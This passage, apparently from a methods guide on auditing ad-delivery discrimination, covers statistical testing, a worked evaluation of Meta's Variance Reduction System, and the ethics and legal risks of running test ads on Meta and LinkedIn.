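Imana and colleagues used Holm's method in the education audit to correct for testing several ad pairs. The auditor calculates a p-value for each pair, which is the chance that a neutral platform would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The smallest of six p-values must be below 0.05 ÷ 6, the next below 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on. Once one fails, that pair and all pairs with larger p-values count as not significant. All five significant results from the neutral college ads passed this stricter test.

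Correcting for multiple tests raises the Z required for the first of six tests from 1.64 to about 2.39, so the audit needs roughly 70% more viewers for the same power. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 2,100 viewers per ad instead of 1,240.

If several pairs test the same hypothesis, the auditor can combine them instead. A simple method is to add up the Z values and divide the sum by the square root of the number of pairs. Three pairs with a Z of 1.2 each are individually insignificant, but together they give 3.6 ÷ √3 = 2.08, which is significant. The method is strongest when the pairs agree. VRS narrowed the racial gap in all 18 comparisons, which would happen in roughly one in 260,000 audits if each comparison were equally likely to go either way.

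The three pairs of ads in the 2021 LinkedIn counts gave conflicting results. In the same audience, the gap in the expected direction was +5.3 points for the driver ads (Z = 1.59), +0.5 for the software engineering ads (Z = 0.15) and −6.1 for the sales ads (Z = −1.56). The combined Z is 0.1, so together the pairs give no evidence that LinkedIn was reproducing the makeup of the employers' workforces.

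The auditor should measure the gap between paired ads within each audience and then combine the gaps, rather than the raw counts. In the education audit's extra runs, the share of Black viewers for a single college's ad differed by nearly 20 points between two audiences. If one ad got a larger share of its viewers from the first audience than its partner did, adding up the counts would create a gap that neither audience had.

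Checking the results repeatedly is a less obvious form of multiple testing. Hourly delivery reports can tempt an auditor to stop as soon as Z passes the cutoff. With five evenly spaced checks, doing so raises the false-alarm rate of a two-sided test from 5% to about 14%. The auditor should choose the running time, the number of pairs and the method of combining them before the first ad starts.

### One ad and a promise about thousands

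The tests so far concern particular ads, but Meta's promises to the Justice Department concern a population of ads. For example, Meta promised a variance for estimated race of 10% or less for 81% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The unit of observation for this promise is an ad, so a test of one ad has a sample size of one even if 100,000 people see it.

An auditor who could draw housing ads at random and measure each one accurately would need the following numbers to show that coverage was below 81%, with the same 5% level and 80% power:

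| True coverage | Ads needed |
|---|---|
| 78% | 1,100 |
| 75% | 280 |
| 70% | 90 |
| 60% | 25 |

If Meta exactly met its target, an auditor running 280 ads would expect about 227 to meet the limit. A count of about 216 or fewer would be statistically significant evidence of a breach.

An outsider can't draw this sample, because there is no public list of US housing ads with their impressions by race. An auditor could buy 280 test ads for $5,600, or $20 each, but they would all be small, run for a day and target people from one state's voter records. Auditors also tend to choose ads they expect to be skewed.

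Three failures in three test ads are strong evidence of a breach only if the ads were chosen at random. If Meta meets its target exactly, 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit, so the chance that three randomly chosen ads all exceed it is 0.19³, or about 0.7%. Three ads picked for their likely skew could all exceed the limit even if Meta met its target.

Measurement error would also misclassify some ads near the limit, even in a perfect random sample. Guidehouse doesn't have to sample, because Meta gives it figures for every housing ad that counts. Test ads are better suited to a narrower question, such as whether VRS keeps variance below 10% for small ads of a given kind.

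### What "no significant skew" leaves open

A Z below the cutoff means that chance could plausibly explain the gap, not that the gap is zero. A small enough audit will find no significant gap even on a badly skewed platform. With the LinkedIn driver ads' sample size and the 1.96 cutoff, an audit would detect a true 5-point gap only about a third of the time. The true gap would have to be about 9 points for the audit to detect it 80% of the time.

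The 95% confidence interval is roughly the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 5.3 ± 6.5 points, or −1.2 to 11.8. The result is compatible with no skew and with a gap of nearly 12 points. On its own, it is therefore weak evidence that LinkedIn delivers ads without skew, even though the audit as a whole found far less skew there than on Facebook.

Some studies conclude that an ad's delivery is fair when they find no statistically significant skew. Corpus and Koenecke, following earlier work, consider delivery to have reached parity if the 99% confidence interval for men's share includes 50%. Campaigns with fewer impressions meet this standard more easily because their intervals are wider. A campaign with 100 impressions, 60 of them to men, has reached parity under this rule because its interval runs from about 47% to 73%, while a campaign with 100,000 impressions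 fails if men receive 50.5%.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of fairness. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, and then assumes that the true gap is at least that large. The auditor concludes equivalence only if there is strong evidence against this assumption. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance in both directions.

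With a tolerance of 5 points, the driver ads fail this test, so the result is undecided. Averaging the three LinkedIn pairs, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a gap of 0.5 points and a 90% interval from −2.8 to 3.7, which passes. This result covers only the average in one audience, and the calculation assumes impressions are independent. It also doesn't show that the driver or sales ads would pass separately, since their gaps are in opposite directions and cancel out in the average.

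Showing that a platform is fair takes more viewers than showing that it isn't. If the true gap is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 1,700 viewers per ad to show that the gap is under 5 percentage points, and 10,700 to show that it is under 2. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,240 viewers per ad, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 7,700.

A tolerance is just as useful when accusing a platform of a violation. The DeVry gap of 8 points is clearly different from zero, but with 1,500 viewers per ad its 95% interval runs from 4.4 to 11.6, so the data fall slightly short of proving a gap of more than 5 points at that confidence level. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops tests for whether a disparity exceeds a stated tolerance. In its simulations with small and moderate samples, an ordinary t-test lost power when the data were lopsided, and a purpose-built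 test did better. The most sensitive tests also raised more false alerts when the true disparity was close to the tolerance, so they are better for deciding where to look than for proving a violation.

Auditors have to choose the tolerance by judging harm, because they can't derive it from statistics. An auditor checking Meta's housing ads could reasonably use the settlement's 5 or 10 points. If a company has promised only to be fair, the auditor has to choose a figure and defend it, and should publish it before running the ads.

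An auditor who finds no skew can also measure how large a skew the audit could have detected. *CleanScore* (2026), an audit method for AI benchmarks, resamples the observed data, adds an advantage of known size and counts how often the audit detects it. With 100 benchmark questions, the audit never detected added advantages of up to 10 points and detected a 20-point advantage only 4% of the time. An ad auditor could add a known skew to simulated delivery counts in the same way and publish the detection rate beside the null result.

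A large number of viewers can't make up for a small number of ads. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) examines 46,912 split tests on Meta in which both versions had the same target audience, budget and bidding. In its strictest check of whether the two versions still reached different kinds of people, the study included only ads that aimed for awareness, used still images and reached each person about once. Only three tests qualified. They covered about 360,000 viewers and showed no evidence of a difference, but the study draws no strong conclusion from so few tests.

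## A worked example: testing Meta's Variance Reduction System

Until 2025, the only outside check on VRS was Guidehouse's review of figures that Meta supplied. That year, Imana and colleagues tested the system itself from an ordinary advertiser's account. They wanted to know whether VRS brings an ad's audience closer to its eligible audience, as the settlement requires, and how it affects the number of people who see the ad and the price of reaching them.

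### The experiment

The auditors chose six ads, none of them for housing. They expected a hair product ad to go mostly to Black women and a golf ad to go mostly to white men. Two ads promoted universities, a field in which their 2024 audit had found racial skew. The last two promoted insurance and a financial product. All six linked to real websites and used the "traffic" objective, which asks Meta to find people likely to click.

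The auditors ran two copies of each ad and declared only one as housing, to switch on VRS. Each copy had a budget of $20, 24 hours to run and its own list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, made up of 7,500 Black men, 7,500 Black women, 7,500 white men and 7,500 white women. The auditors measured race in half of the pairs and sex in the other half, and repeated every test on three sets of lists:

6 ads × 2 traits × 3 repetitions = 36 pairs

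The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions and none had fewer than 1,100, so all of them belonged to the settlement's larger size class.

Only Meta can calculate the true eligible ratio, so the auditors instead used the average delivery ratio of all the ads they had declared as housing. That average was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. They reasoned that if VRS works, each ad's delivery ratio is close to its eligible ratio, and deviations in either direction roughly cancel out.

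### What happened to delivery

VRS made a large difference to delivery by race. The 18 pairs were distributed as follows:

| Variance for race | Undeclared copies | Copies declared as housing |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 18 | 0 |
| Between 5% and 10% | 0 | 3 |
| Below 5% | 0 | 15 |

Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair product ad's impressions when it was undeclared and 43% to 44% when the auditors declared it as housing. The eligible ratio was 42%, so the ad's variance fell from between 18% and 23% to between 1% and 2%.

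The results for sex are much less informative. In 15 of the 18 pairs, the undeclared copy already had a variance below 5%, so VRS had little to correct. It reduced the variance further in only some of them. These pairs don't show whether VRS can correct a large skew by sex. To test that, an auditor would need ads that skew more strongly, such as the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads from the 2019 study.

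### Whether the baseline builds in the answer

Measuring VRS against the average of its own ads is partly circular, because the average can show whether the ads reached similar audiences but not whether those audiences matched the eligible one. If VRS pushed every ad's audience to 30% Black when the eligible audience was 42% Black, the average would be 30%, and the ads would appear to have almost no variance even though each missed its target by 12 percentage points.

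Imana and colleagues made a partly independent check by estimating how many people on their lists Meta had matched to accounts. By that estimate, the matched audiences were 43% Black and 45% male. Both figures are within a point of the averages they had used, so a large systematic error is unlikely.

The match rates aren't quite the eligible ratio, which is weighted by impressions. If the Black users in the audience had each seen 20% more ads than the white users, the eligible ratio would be:

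(0.43 × 1.2) ÷ (0.43 × 1.2 + 0.57) = 47.5% Black

An ad that was 42% Black would then have a variance of 5.5% and miss the stricter threshold. A modest error in the baseline could therefore change the count of 15 ads below 5%. The count is also slightly generous because each ad was included in its own baseline. With 18 ads, leaving an ad out of its baseline would raise its variance by one part in 17, for example from 4.8% to 5.1%.

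The hair product result holds whatever the eligible ratio was. The Black shares of the declared and undeclared copies differed by at least 16 points. The variances of two copies always add up to at least the gap between their Black shares, so at least one copy missed the eligible ratio by 8 points or more. It was almost certainly the undeclared copy, because the match rates put the eligible ratio near 43%.

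### Whether the label does more than switch on VRS

Imana and colleagues inferred from public statements by Meta and the Justice Department that declaring an ad as housing turns VRS on. According to Meta's developer guide *Special Ad Categories*, the declaration also prevents an advertiser from choosing viewers by gender, excluding locations, using lookalike audiences or setting bid multipliers. The auditors gave both copies of the ad the same targeting, so most of these limits should have made no difference.

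Other settings are harder to rule out. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* warns that each campaign setting can affect who sees an ad. It singles out automatic placement, which lets Meta choose where an ad appears, such as on Facebook or Instagram. Imana and colleagues say they matched the ad's content, budget and audience makeup between copies, but they don't list placement. If the housing label changed the mix of placements, any resulting change in who saw the ad would look like an effect of VRS.

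Another of their experiments helps to answer this objection, although they designed it for a different purpose. They ran the hair product ad again on three audiences, declaring it as an employment ad and as a credit ad:

| Declared as | Share of impressions to Black users | Variance from a 42% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% to 65% | 18% to 23% |
| Employment or credit | 55% to 60% | 13% to 18% |
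| Housing | 43% to 44% | 1% to 2% |

Meta restricts targeting in the same way for housing, employment and credit ads. If those restrictions had balanced the audience, the employment and credit labels would have done so too. The remaining explanation is something specific to the housing label, and VRS is the only such mechanism that Meta and the Justice Department have described. This is strong evidence that VRS itself reduced the racial skew.

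### The gap between housing and the voluntary categories

The auditors ran the employment and credit versions to see whether VRS works equally well where Meta adopted it voluntarily. It worked less well there for this ad. All the employment and credit copies stayed above 10% variance, and their delivery was much closer to the undeclared ad's than to the housing ad's. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta tolerates larger gaps in these categories.

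This conclusion rests on a single ad for a hair product, and real job or loan ads might behave differently. One possible reason is the multiplier that VRS applies to an ad's bid. For housing ads, Timmaraju and colleagues derived its fixed values from past auctions that included housing ads. If Meta calculates separate values for employment ads, they may suit a typical job ad but be too weak for a hair product ad with a very strong skew. Meta could also have deliberately chosen a weaker setting. Testing several different ads would help distinguish these explanations, though the auditors would have to avoid real job ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare them.

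The finding shows that the employment and credit labels don't guarantee the balance that the housing label produced. An employer relying on Meta's announcement that VRS covers job ads would have no reason to expect job ads to get different results from housing ads.

Later, in January 2025, Meta replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services, so the 2025 results for credit ads may not describe how Meta treats these ads now.

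### What eighteen passes out of eighteen can prove

The settlement required variance for estimated race to be 10% or less for 81% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions. All 18 test ads that measured race met the 10% limit, but this may not prove that Meta kept its promise.

If the true coverage is p, the chance that 18 randomly chosen ads all pass is p¹⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.847. If the 18 ads were a random, independent sample, an auditor could therefore say with 95% confidence that coverage was above about 85%. At the 5% threshold, where 15 of the 18 passed, the same kind of calculation gives a lower limit of about 62%, just above the target of 61%.

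The ads were not a random sample, since the auditors picked all six because they expected skewed delivery or saw a risk of it. They also ran each ad three times, and those runs were not independent, because runs of the same ad tend to succeed or fail together. If each ad counts only once, six passes out of six give a lower limit of about 61%, well below the 81% target.

Meta's figures also suggest that the test ads were unusual. Guidehouse reports that from January to April 2024, 82.9% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race. If the test ads had been ordinary housing ads with that pass rate, the chance of 18 passes in a row would have been 0.829¹⁸, or about 3%.

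The audit may have given VRS an easier task than usual. The lists contained only Black and white voters, so it had to balance two groups instead of four. Race also coincided with location, which may have given the system information about race that it wouldn't have with an ordinary audience. In Meta's live test, VRS eliminated only 30% to 54% of the cases where an ad missed the 10% limit for race, whereas in the audit it eliminated all of them. VRS may also have improved between the two tests.

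The audit therefore supports the claim that VRS can correct a large racial skew in small ads. It doesn't support any particular coverage figure, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Meta's compliance reports.

### Fewer people for the same money

Turning VRS on reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average across all 36 pairs and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These figures largely measure the same effect. If an ad spends the same budget on 9.82% fewer people, the cost per person rises by 10.9% (1 ÷ 0.9018 = 1.109). The average of 36 separate percentage changes can easily differ from that by about a percentage point.

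Given how VRS works, an auditor would expect it to raise costs. Without VRS, Meta spends the advertiser's budget where its models predict the best return. A higher multiplier lets the ad win auctions it would otherwise have lost, for viewers who tend to be more expensive, while a lower one makes it lose some auctions it could have won cheaply. The same budget therefore buys fewer viewers.

Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could change how it prices these ads and absorb part of the cost, rather than leaving it all to the advertiser. They also suggest requiring VRS to deliver at least as many impressions as the ad would have had without it.

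The evidence for the cost increase is weaker than the evidence on race, for three reasons:

- **Competition.** Rival advertisers may have bid more for one copy's audience than for the other's. A difference of 10% in reach could arise this way in a single pair. Chance would rarely produce it as an average over 36 pairs, but Imana and colleagues give no margin of error for the average.
- **The label.** The employment and credit runs help to show that VRS caused the change in racial mix, but the paper does not compare their reach with that of the housing copies. Some of the lost reach could therefore come from another effect of the housing label.
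- **The choice of ads.** Every undeclared ad in the race tests had a variance above 10%. An ordinary housing ad with a smaller skew needs less correction and might lose fewer viewers.

The auditors' public data allow a simple check on the role of chance. If VRS had no effect on reach, the declared copy would do worse in about half of the 36 pairs, and it would do worse in 24 or more only about 3% of the time. The paper reports that it did worse in a majority of pairs but doesn't give the number, which anyone can count from the files listed in *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* (2025).

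The audit's ads ran for one day, but in Meta's own experiment, Timmaraju and colleagues found that the effect of VRS on variance grew sharply for a few days and settled after about two weeks. The cost for a landlord who advertises for a month could therefore be higher or lower than in the audit.

### Whether both groups lost

Leveling down means closing a gap by showing an ad less to the better-served group without showing it more to the other. In *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) found through simulations that fairness measures can level down access to ads unless the platform shares the cost.

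Imana and colleagues looked for this effect in the six pairs that used the hair product ad. In all three pairs that measured sex and one of the three that measured race, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when VRS was on, including the group VRS was meant to help. In another race pair, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain in the other.

The version of the paper presented at the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) contained a mistake in the reach and cost figures for men. The corrected version fixes the charts and text and states that the conclusions still hold. The count depends on this correction because three of the four cases compare men with women, so readers should take it from the corrected version.

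The paper lists one of these three cases among the pairs in which both groups lost viewers, but also as one of two exceptions to the significant rise in cost. This is puzzling because reaching fewer men and fewer women on a fixed budget has to raise the average cost per person. Either the loss was small or the ad didn't spend all of its $20.

Both groups losing viewers in four of six pairs is not much evidence in any case. Competition from rival advertisers can make a whole audience more expensive, which reduces reach for both groups. If VRS had no effect and competition always moved both groups in the same direction, both would lose viewers in about half of the pairs. At least four of the six pairs would then show a loss for both about 34% of the time. If the two groups moved independently, the figure would be about 4%. The true figure is probably between the two.

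The average over 36 pairs is better evidence that VRS reduces reach. The six hair product pairs show how both groups can lose reach, but they can't establish how often that happens, and they aren't direct evidence about housing ads.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues then asked whether this cost was unavoidable. They compared VRS with a simple alternative, budget-splitting, in which the advertiser runs a separate campaign for each group. They divided $20 equally among campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad that used VRS. They again ran 36 comparisons with the same six ads.

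Budget-splitting reached more people than VRS in the vast majority of comparisons, among Black, white, male and female users alike. Both options had the same total budget, so budget-splitting also cost less per person reached. The method is easy to understand because the advertiser can see how much went to each group. It also sets aside money for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women, which VRS doesn't consider.

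The comparison gives budget-splitting an important advantage, because the auditors knew each voter's race from public records and could put people in the right campaign. Meta has to estimate race, and in North Carolina nearly half of the people BISG labels Black are white. Within a campaign for people labeled Black, Meta's delivery system could still favor some viewers over others, so part of the racial skew could return.

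Budget-splitting would also remove a privacy protection. With VRS, Meta adjusts bids without knowing any individual's race, but to split a budget by race, it would have to sort people into racial groups before showing them the ad.

Housing advertisers couldn't easily split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta doesn't let them target by gender and most don't know the race of the people they want to reach. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budget for them, as its tools already do for other purposes. They present the method as a sign that better options exist, not as a finished replacement for VRS.

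Equal spending also doesn't guarantee equal delivery, as Corpus and Koenecke found when they tried budget-splitting on Google for the state agency's campaigns. In the campaign that maximized clicks, men's share of the spending fell from 56.3% to 49.9%, but they still received more than half of the impressions. In the campaign that maximized conversions, men's share of impressions rose from 48.6% to 52.6%, so the split replaced a small skew towards women with a larger one towards men. To equalize delivery, an advertiser would have to keep adjusting the budgets as prices changed.

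Their results also qualify the claim about cost, because separate campaigns for men and women cost more per impression than the original unsplit campaign. Imana and colleagues compared budget-splitting with VRS, not with an ad that had no fairness measure, so budget-splitting may well be cheaper than VRS and still cost more than using neither.

Google can't assign a gender to every user, so campaigns aimed only at men or only at women miss the users it labels "unknown". Corpus and Koenecke therefore also ran campaigns that combined one gender with the unknown group, which cost less than the single-gender campaigns. In the campaign that maximized clicks, the skew barely changed, and men received 54.7% of the impressions compared with 55.0% before. In the other campaign, men received 49.4%, close to an even split.

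Together, these experiments make it plausible that Meta could balance an audience more cheaply than VRS does, but they don't show that it could do so with its current estimated race data and privacy protections.

### Meta's response and the lack of a replication

Meta does not appear to have published a reply to the evaluation. When it launched the system, Meta (2023) said that VRS would "help ensure an equitable distribution of ads" and described the changes as early. Its engineers published results that year on variance, but not on reach or cost to advertisers, so those results can't be used to check the auditors' figures. Meta could test the auditors' findings with much better data than any outsider has, because it can show the same ad to random halves of one audience, with VRS on for one half and off for the other.

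In FAccT's *Announcing Best Paper Awards* (2025), the committee praised the evaluation for showing that measures against discrimination can make an ad less useful without improving people's access to opportunity. This praise is no substitute for a second experiment. No other team appears to have repeated the test of VRS, and the Google study examined a different platform and method.

Anyone who repeats the audit now will need to change the design, because Meta has required advertisers to declare ads for financial products and services since January 2025. The auditors chose their insurance and financial ads knowing this change was coming, but neither could safely run undeclared today. That leaves the hair product, golf and university ads, and an auditor should add others that skew strongly by sex.

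Running an ad under the wrong label is also risky because Meta warns in its guide that it may pause the ad until the advertiser fixes the category. The 2025 test ads ran as planned, but in a later audit Meta might pause one copy of a pair partway through, which would ruin the comparison.

A new test could fix several weaknesses. Reversing the audiences would separate race from location. Fixing the placement of both copies would remove one possible effect of the label. Running some copies under the employment label and comparing their reach would show how much of the lost reach comes from the housing label itself. Even if all 36 pairs were doubled, the ads would cost less than $3,000 at 2025 budgets.

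## Ethics, platform rules and legal risk

A test ad reaches people who never agreed to join an experiment, and the results may embarrass the company that delivers it. Before buying any ads, an auditor has to decide what to advertise, whose names to upload, how much to disclose and which legal risks to accept.

### What viewers get from a test ad

Auditors should advertise things that exist. Imana and colleagues linked every ad in their 2021 job audit to a real vacancy, and in their evaluation of VRS they linked to real websites so that people who clicked wouldn't waste their time. A made-up job could take up hours of applicants' time, and it would also make a worse test, because the link is part of the content that shapes delivery. Auditors should check each listing on the day the ad runs and stop the ad if the listing has closed.

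The advertised companies usually have no say in the test ads. Ali and colleagues note that the sites they advertised had no connection to their study. Such a company gets free visitors, but it may also get applications it didn't want, and if it advertises on the same platform, the test ad bids against its own ads. At $50 per ad, neither problem is likely to matter. Facebook attaches every ad to a page, and the page's name shouldn't suggest that the employer placed the ad.

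Each time a test ad wins an auction, it displaces another ad, which can harm the viewer if the displaced ad offered a better opportunity. Imana and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their education audit, because earlier research links for-profit colleges to high debt and poor outcomes, particularly for Black students. They note that they spent only a few hundred dollars, while the median for-profit college spends more than $4,000 on marketing for each student it recruits. At that rate, $400 of ads would recruit about 0.1 students on average. This estimate assumes that test ads work about as well as the colleges' own, but even if they worked twice as well, the expected harm would be small.

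Clicking on a test ad can also affect users after the test ends. Meta's predictions draw on a user's past interactions with colleges, so someone who clicks on a test ad for a for-profit college may see more such ads later. An outside auditor can't measure this effect and can only limit it by keeping the test small.

### When the audit itself steers opportunities

An audit that finds skewed ad delivery has also contributed to it. In the DeVry test, 52% of the people who saw the for-profit college's ad were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's ad. With 1,500 viewers per ad, that gap means about 120 more Black people saw an ad for a college that had faced legal scrutiny. In a job audit, the same gap would mean that about 120 people in the disadvantaged group did not see a job ad that they otherwise would have.

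The published audits limited this harm. Ali and colleagues ran most of their ads in categories such as entertainment, and advertised jobs and housing only to check that the same effects appeared there. Imana and colleagues targeted their education ads at equal numbers of Black and white people. Their method doesn't require this, but they didn't want the audit itself to discriminate.

An audience that is balanced by race overall can still be unbalanced in each city. To infer race from location, an auditor might target Black voters in Raleigh and white voters in Charlotte. No white voter in Raleigh or Black voter in Charlotte can then see the ad. This hardly matters if the ad is for golf equipment, but if it is for a local job or apartment, the auditor is choosing by race who hears about it. Civil rights laws are meant to prevent this, and a research purpose may not be a complete defense.

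Running the ads again with a reversed audience includes the people excluded from the first run. The VRS evaluation omitted that step to save money, which is easier to justify because none of its ads were for jobs or housing. An auditor testing job ads on Meta for skew by sex can avoid this exclusion entirely, because Meta reports viewers' sex, so the audience list doesn't have to separate men and women by place.

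### Which label to put on the ad

The obvious way to test VRS is to run a real housing ad twice and declare only one copy as housing, but Imana and colleagues avoided this because Meta might reject the undeclared copy and the account's future ads. The undeclared copy would also deny its viewers the protection the settlement was meant to give them.

They instead declared ordinary ads as housing ads, which adds a protection rather than removing one. They argue that this poses no risk to users and say that, to their knowledge, Meta doesn't reject ads for carrying the label unnecessarily. Corpus and Koenecke likewise describe the label as an option for advertisers who want VRS to adjust their ads' delivery.

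The argument is sound, but the label is still inaccurate, and Meta's tolerance of it in 2025 is not written permission. The copies with VRS also reached about a tenth fewer people, so the label took away some people's chance to see the university ads.

Auditors who work with a willing advertiser, as Corpus and Koenecke did, don't have to invent an ad or upload a list of voters. But they give up the control needed to isolate the cause of a skew.

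### The people on the uploaded list

Auditors upload the names of voters who have not consented. Imana and colleagues argue that the added privacy risk is minimal, because the records are already public and Meta reports only totals. Asking 30,000 people for permission would also leave a small, unrepresentative group of volunteers.

People who register to vote don't expect their names to end up in an advertising account, and a record being public doesn't make every use of it fair. State law may also restrict the use. California, for instance, limits voter data to purposes such as elections, scholarship and journalism, while Georgia forbids commercial use. An auditor who buys ads with a voter list should get legal advice on whether that counts as commercial use.

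The upload can also give Meta information that it didn't have. To estimate match rates, Imana and colleagues uploaded each demographic group as a separate list, so every account that Meta matched to one list belonged to someone of the same recorded race or sex. Meta only estimates race, from surname and place of residence, so an auditor who separates the lists by race may accidentally give it more accurate data. Giving the lists uninformative names helps, though it doesn't hide the pattern from someone who knows the audit's design. The auditor should delete the lists from the advertising account as soon as the analysis is done.

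*Longitudinal Relational Publics and their Discursive Overlap with Issue Publics* (2026) makes heavier use of voter records than an ad audit does, linking them to individual accounts on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers matched only people who gave the same name and location in both places, which excluded anyone who presented themselves differently on X. They still describe serious ethical implications, including careless use of the categories in official records. An ad audit is less intrusive because it doesn't follow individuals, but the auditor should still keep only the fields that the test needs.

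Buying personal data is a worse alternative. Corpus and Koenecke cite research in which data brokers' demographic labels were less accurate than a coin flip, and they warn that a government agency that buys from brokers could lose public trust. Using Google's own gender labels avoids buying data, but it overrides people's control over how a company classifies them. Corpus and Koenecke accept this drawback because, without any labels, nobody could see or correct the skew.

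### What ethics boards have decided

US universities have institutional review boards that check research on people. The boards have raised no published objection to test-ad audits:

| Audit | Outcome of ethics review |
|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, 2019 | Exempt (Northeastern University) |
| Imana and colleagues, job ads, 2021 | Exempt |
| Imana and colleagues, education ads, 2024 | Approved (University of Southern California and Princeton) |

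"Exempt" research is within the review board's remit but falls into a low-risk category that doesn't need full committee review. Researchers should let the board decide whether a study is exempt, and should describe the list upload and the ads' effects on viewers as well as the totals they will analyze.

An ethics review board mainly weighs risks to participants, not to rival advertisers or the platform, and its approval does not protect against a lawsuit. Newspapers and advocacy groups usually have no such board, but they can ask an independent one to review the plan, or at least get a written review from someone outside the project.

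### Deceiving the platform

A careful test ad contains no false statement about what it offers, but the auditor conceals the ad's purpose. The platform believes it is selling ads to someone who wants customers. If it knew about the audit, it could treat the test ads differently and invalidate the results.

Fair housing groups have long used deception to test for discrimination. They send paired testers, for example a Black and a white person with similar incomes, to ask a landlord about the same apartment. The testers pretend to want a home because a landlord who discriminates won't do so in front of a known investigator. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black tester who received false information about available apartments could sue under the Fair Housing Act, even though she never intended to rent one. The federal government has funded this kind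 of testing for decades.

An ad auditor deceives the platform less than a tester deceives a landlord, because the auditor pays the normal price for a normal service, while the tester takes up the landlord's time for nothing. The ads in the main VRS test had a combined budget of $1,440, an amount Meta earned in less than half a second in 2021. Other advertisers are also little affected, because an advertiser who loses one slot can spend the money on the next.

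The comparison with housing testers is weaker in other respects. A tester deals with one landlord, but a test ad involves thousands of bystanders. An advertiser also accepts a contract, which a person inquiring about an apartment usually doesn't. The Supreme Court's ruling protects a tester who received false information about housing, but it doesn't establish that an auditor may sue a platform or that a court would excuse a breach of the platform's terms.

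The case for tolerating deception in an audit is strongest when the auditor can't get the information openly, lies only about the motive for running the ads, and publishes the method afterward. That case doesn't cover impersonating an employer or inventing a job.

### What the platform's terms allow

The published ad audits used only what Meta and LinkedIn offer to any advertiser. In 2021, Imana and colleagues avoided creating fictional users, partly because most platforms forbid experimental accounts. They followed the terms of service and collected their results through the official tools.

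An auditor should check Meta's current rules on two points. Its terms for uploaded lists have required advertisers to confirm that they have the right to use the data. Its advertising policies have also allowed advertisers to use ad results only to assess their own campaigns, which could be a problem for an auditor who plans to publish them.

New York University's Ad Observatory relied on volunteers who installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. It argued that the extension collected information about people who hadn't consented, and it cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A commission official replied that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

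Soon afterward, Ramya Krishnan, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, said that companies like Facebook had used their terms "as a cudgel against public interest research" (Knight Institute, *Institute staff attorney warns of legal obstacles to public interest research*). Test-ad audits are less exposed than the Ad Observatory was, because they don't install software or collect other people's posts. But they rely completely on an account that the platform can close.

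A suspended auditor would have little recourse. In fall 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by canceling its Facebook account. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the court held Meta was protected by Section 230, which shields online services from liability as publishers. That case didn't involve a paying advertiser, so a court might treat an auditor's claim differently, but it would be unwise to plan an audit around winning such a suit. Exporting delivery figures throughout the run is safer, because a suspension then wouldn't destroy the results already paid for.

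### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. The Justice Department and some platforms used to argue that violating a website's terms could break this law. In a 2022 white paper, the Knight Institute reported that the threat of liability had led journalists and researchers to weaken or abandon their projects.

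Courts have since narrowed the risk of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to create fictional profiles on job sites to test for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., whether this would be a crime. One of them, Alan Mislove, was also an author of the 2019 Facebook study. The judge concluded that violating a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced prosecution under it.

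In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a license-plate database in exchange for money hadn't exceeded his authorized access. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, an advertiser who opens an ordinary account and reads its own reports doesn't exceed authorized access just because the platform objects to its motive. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can put part of a computer off limits, or whether this takes a technical barrier such as a password.

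In May 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself to justify charges. But the policy doesn't bind private companies or states with their own computer-crime laws, and the department can change it.

The legal risk is greater after a platform has clearly withdrawn permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that Power Ventures had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and evading a technical block. An auditor who receives such a letter should stop and call a lawyer rather than open a new account.

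Auditors who use AI agents to run their campaigns should assume that they remain responsible for what the agents do. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order barring Perplexity's shopping tool from buying items for users on Amazon. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking law. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *9th circuit* coverage, reads the decision to mean that a person does the accessing, and that it is hard to work out which person.

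### Lawsuits and the missing safe harbor

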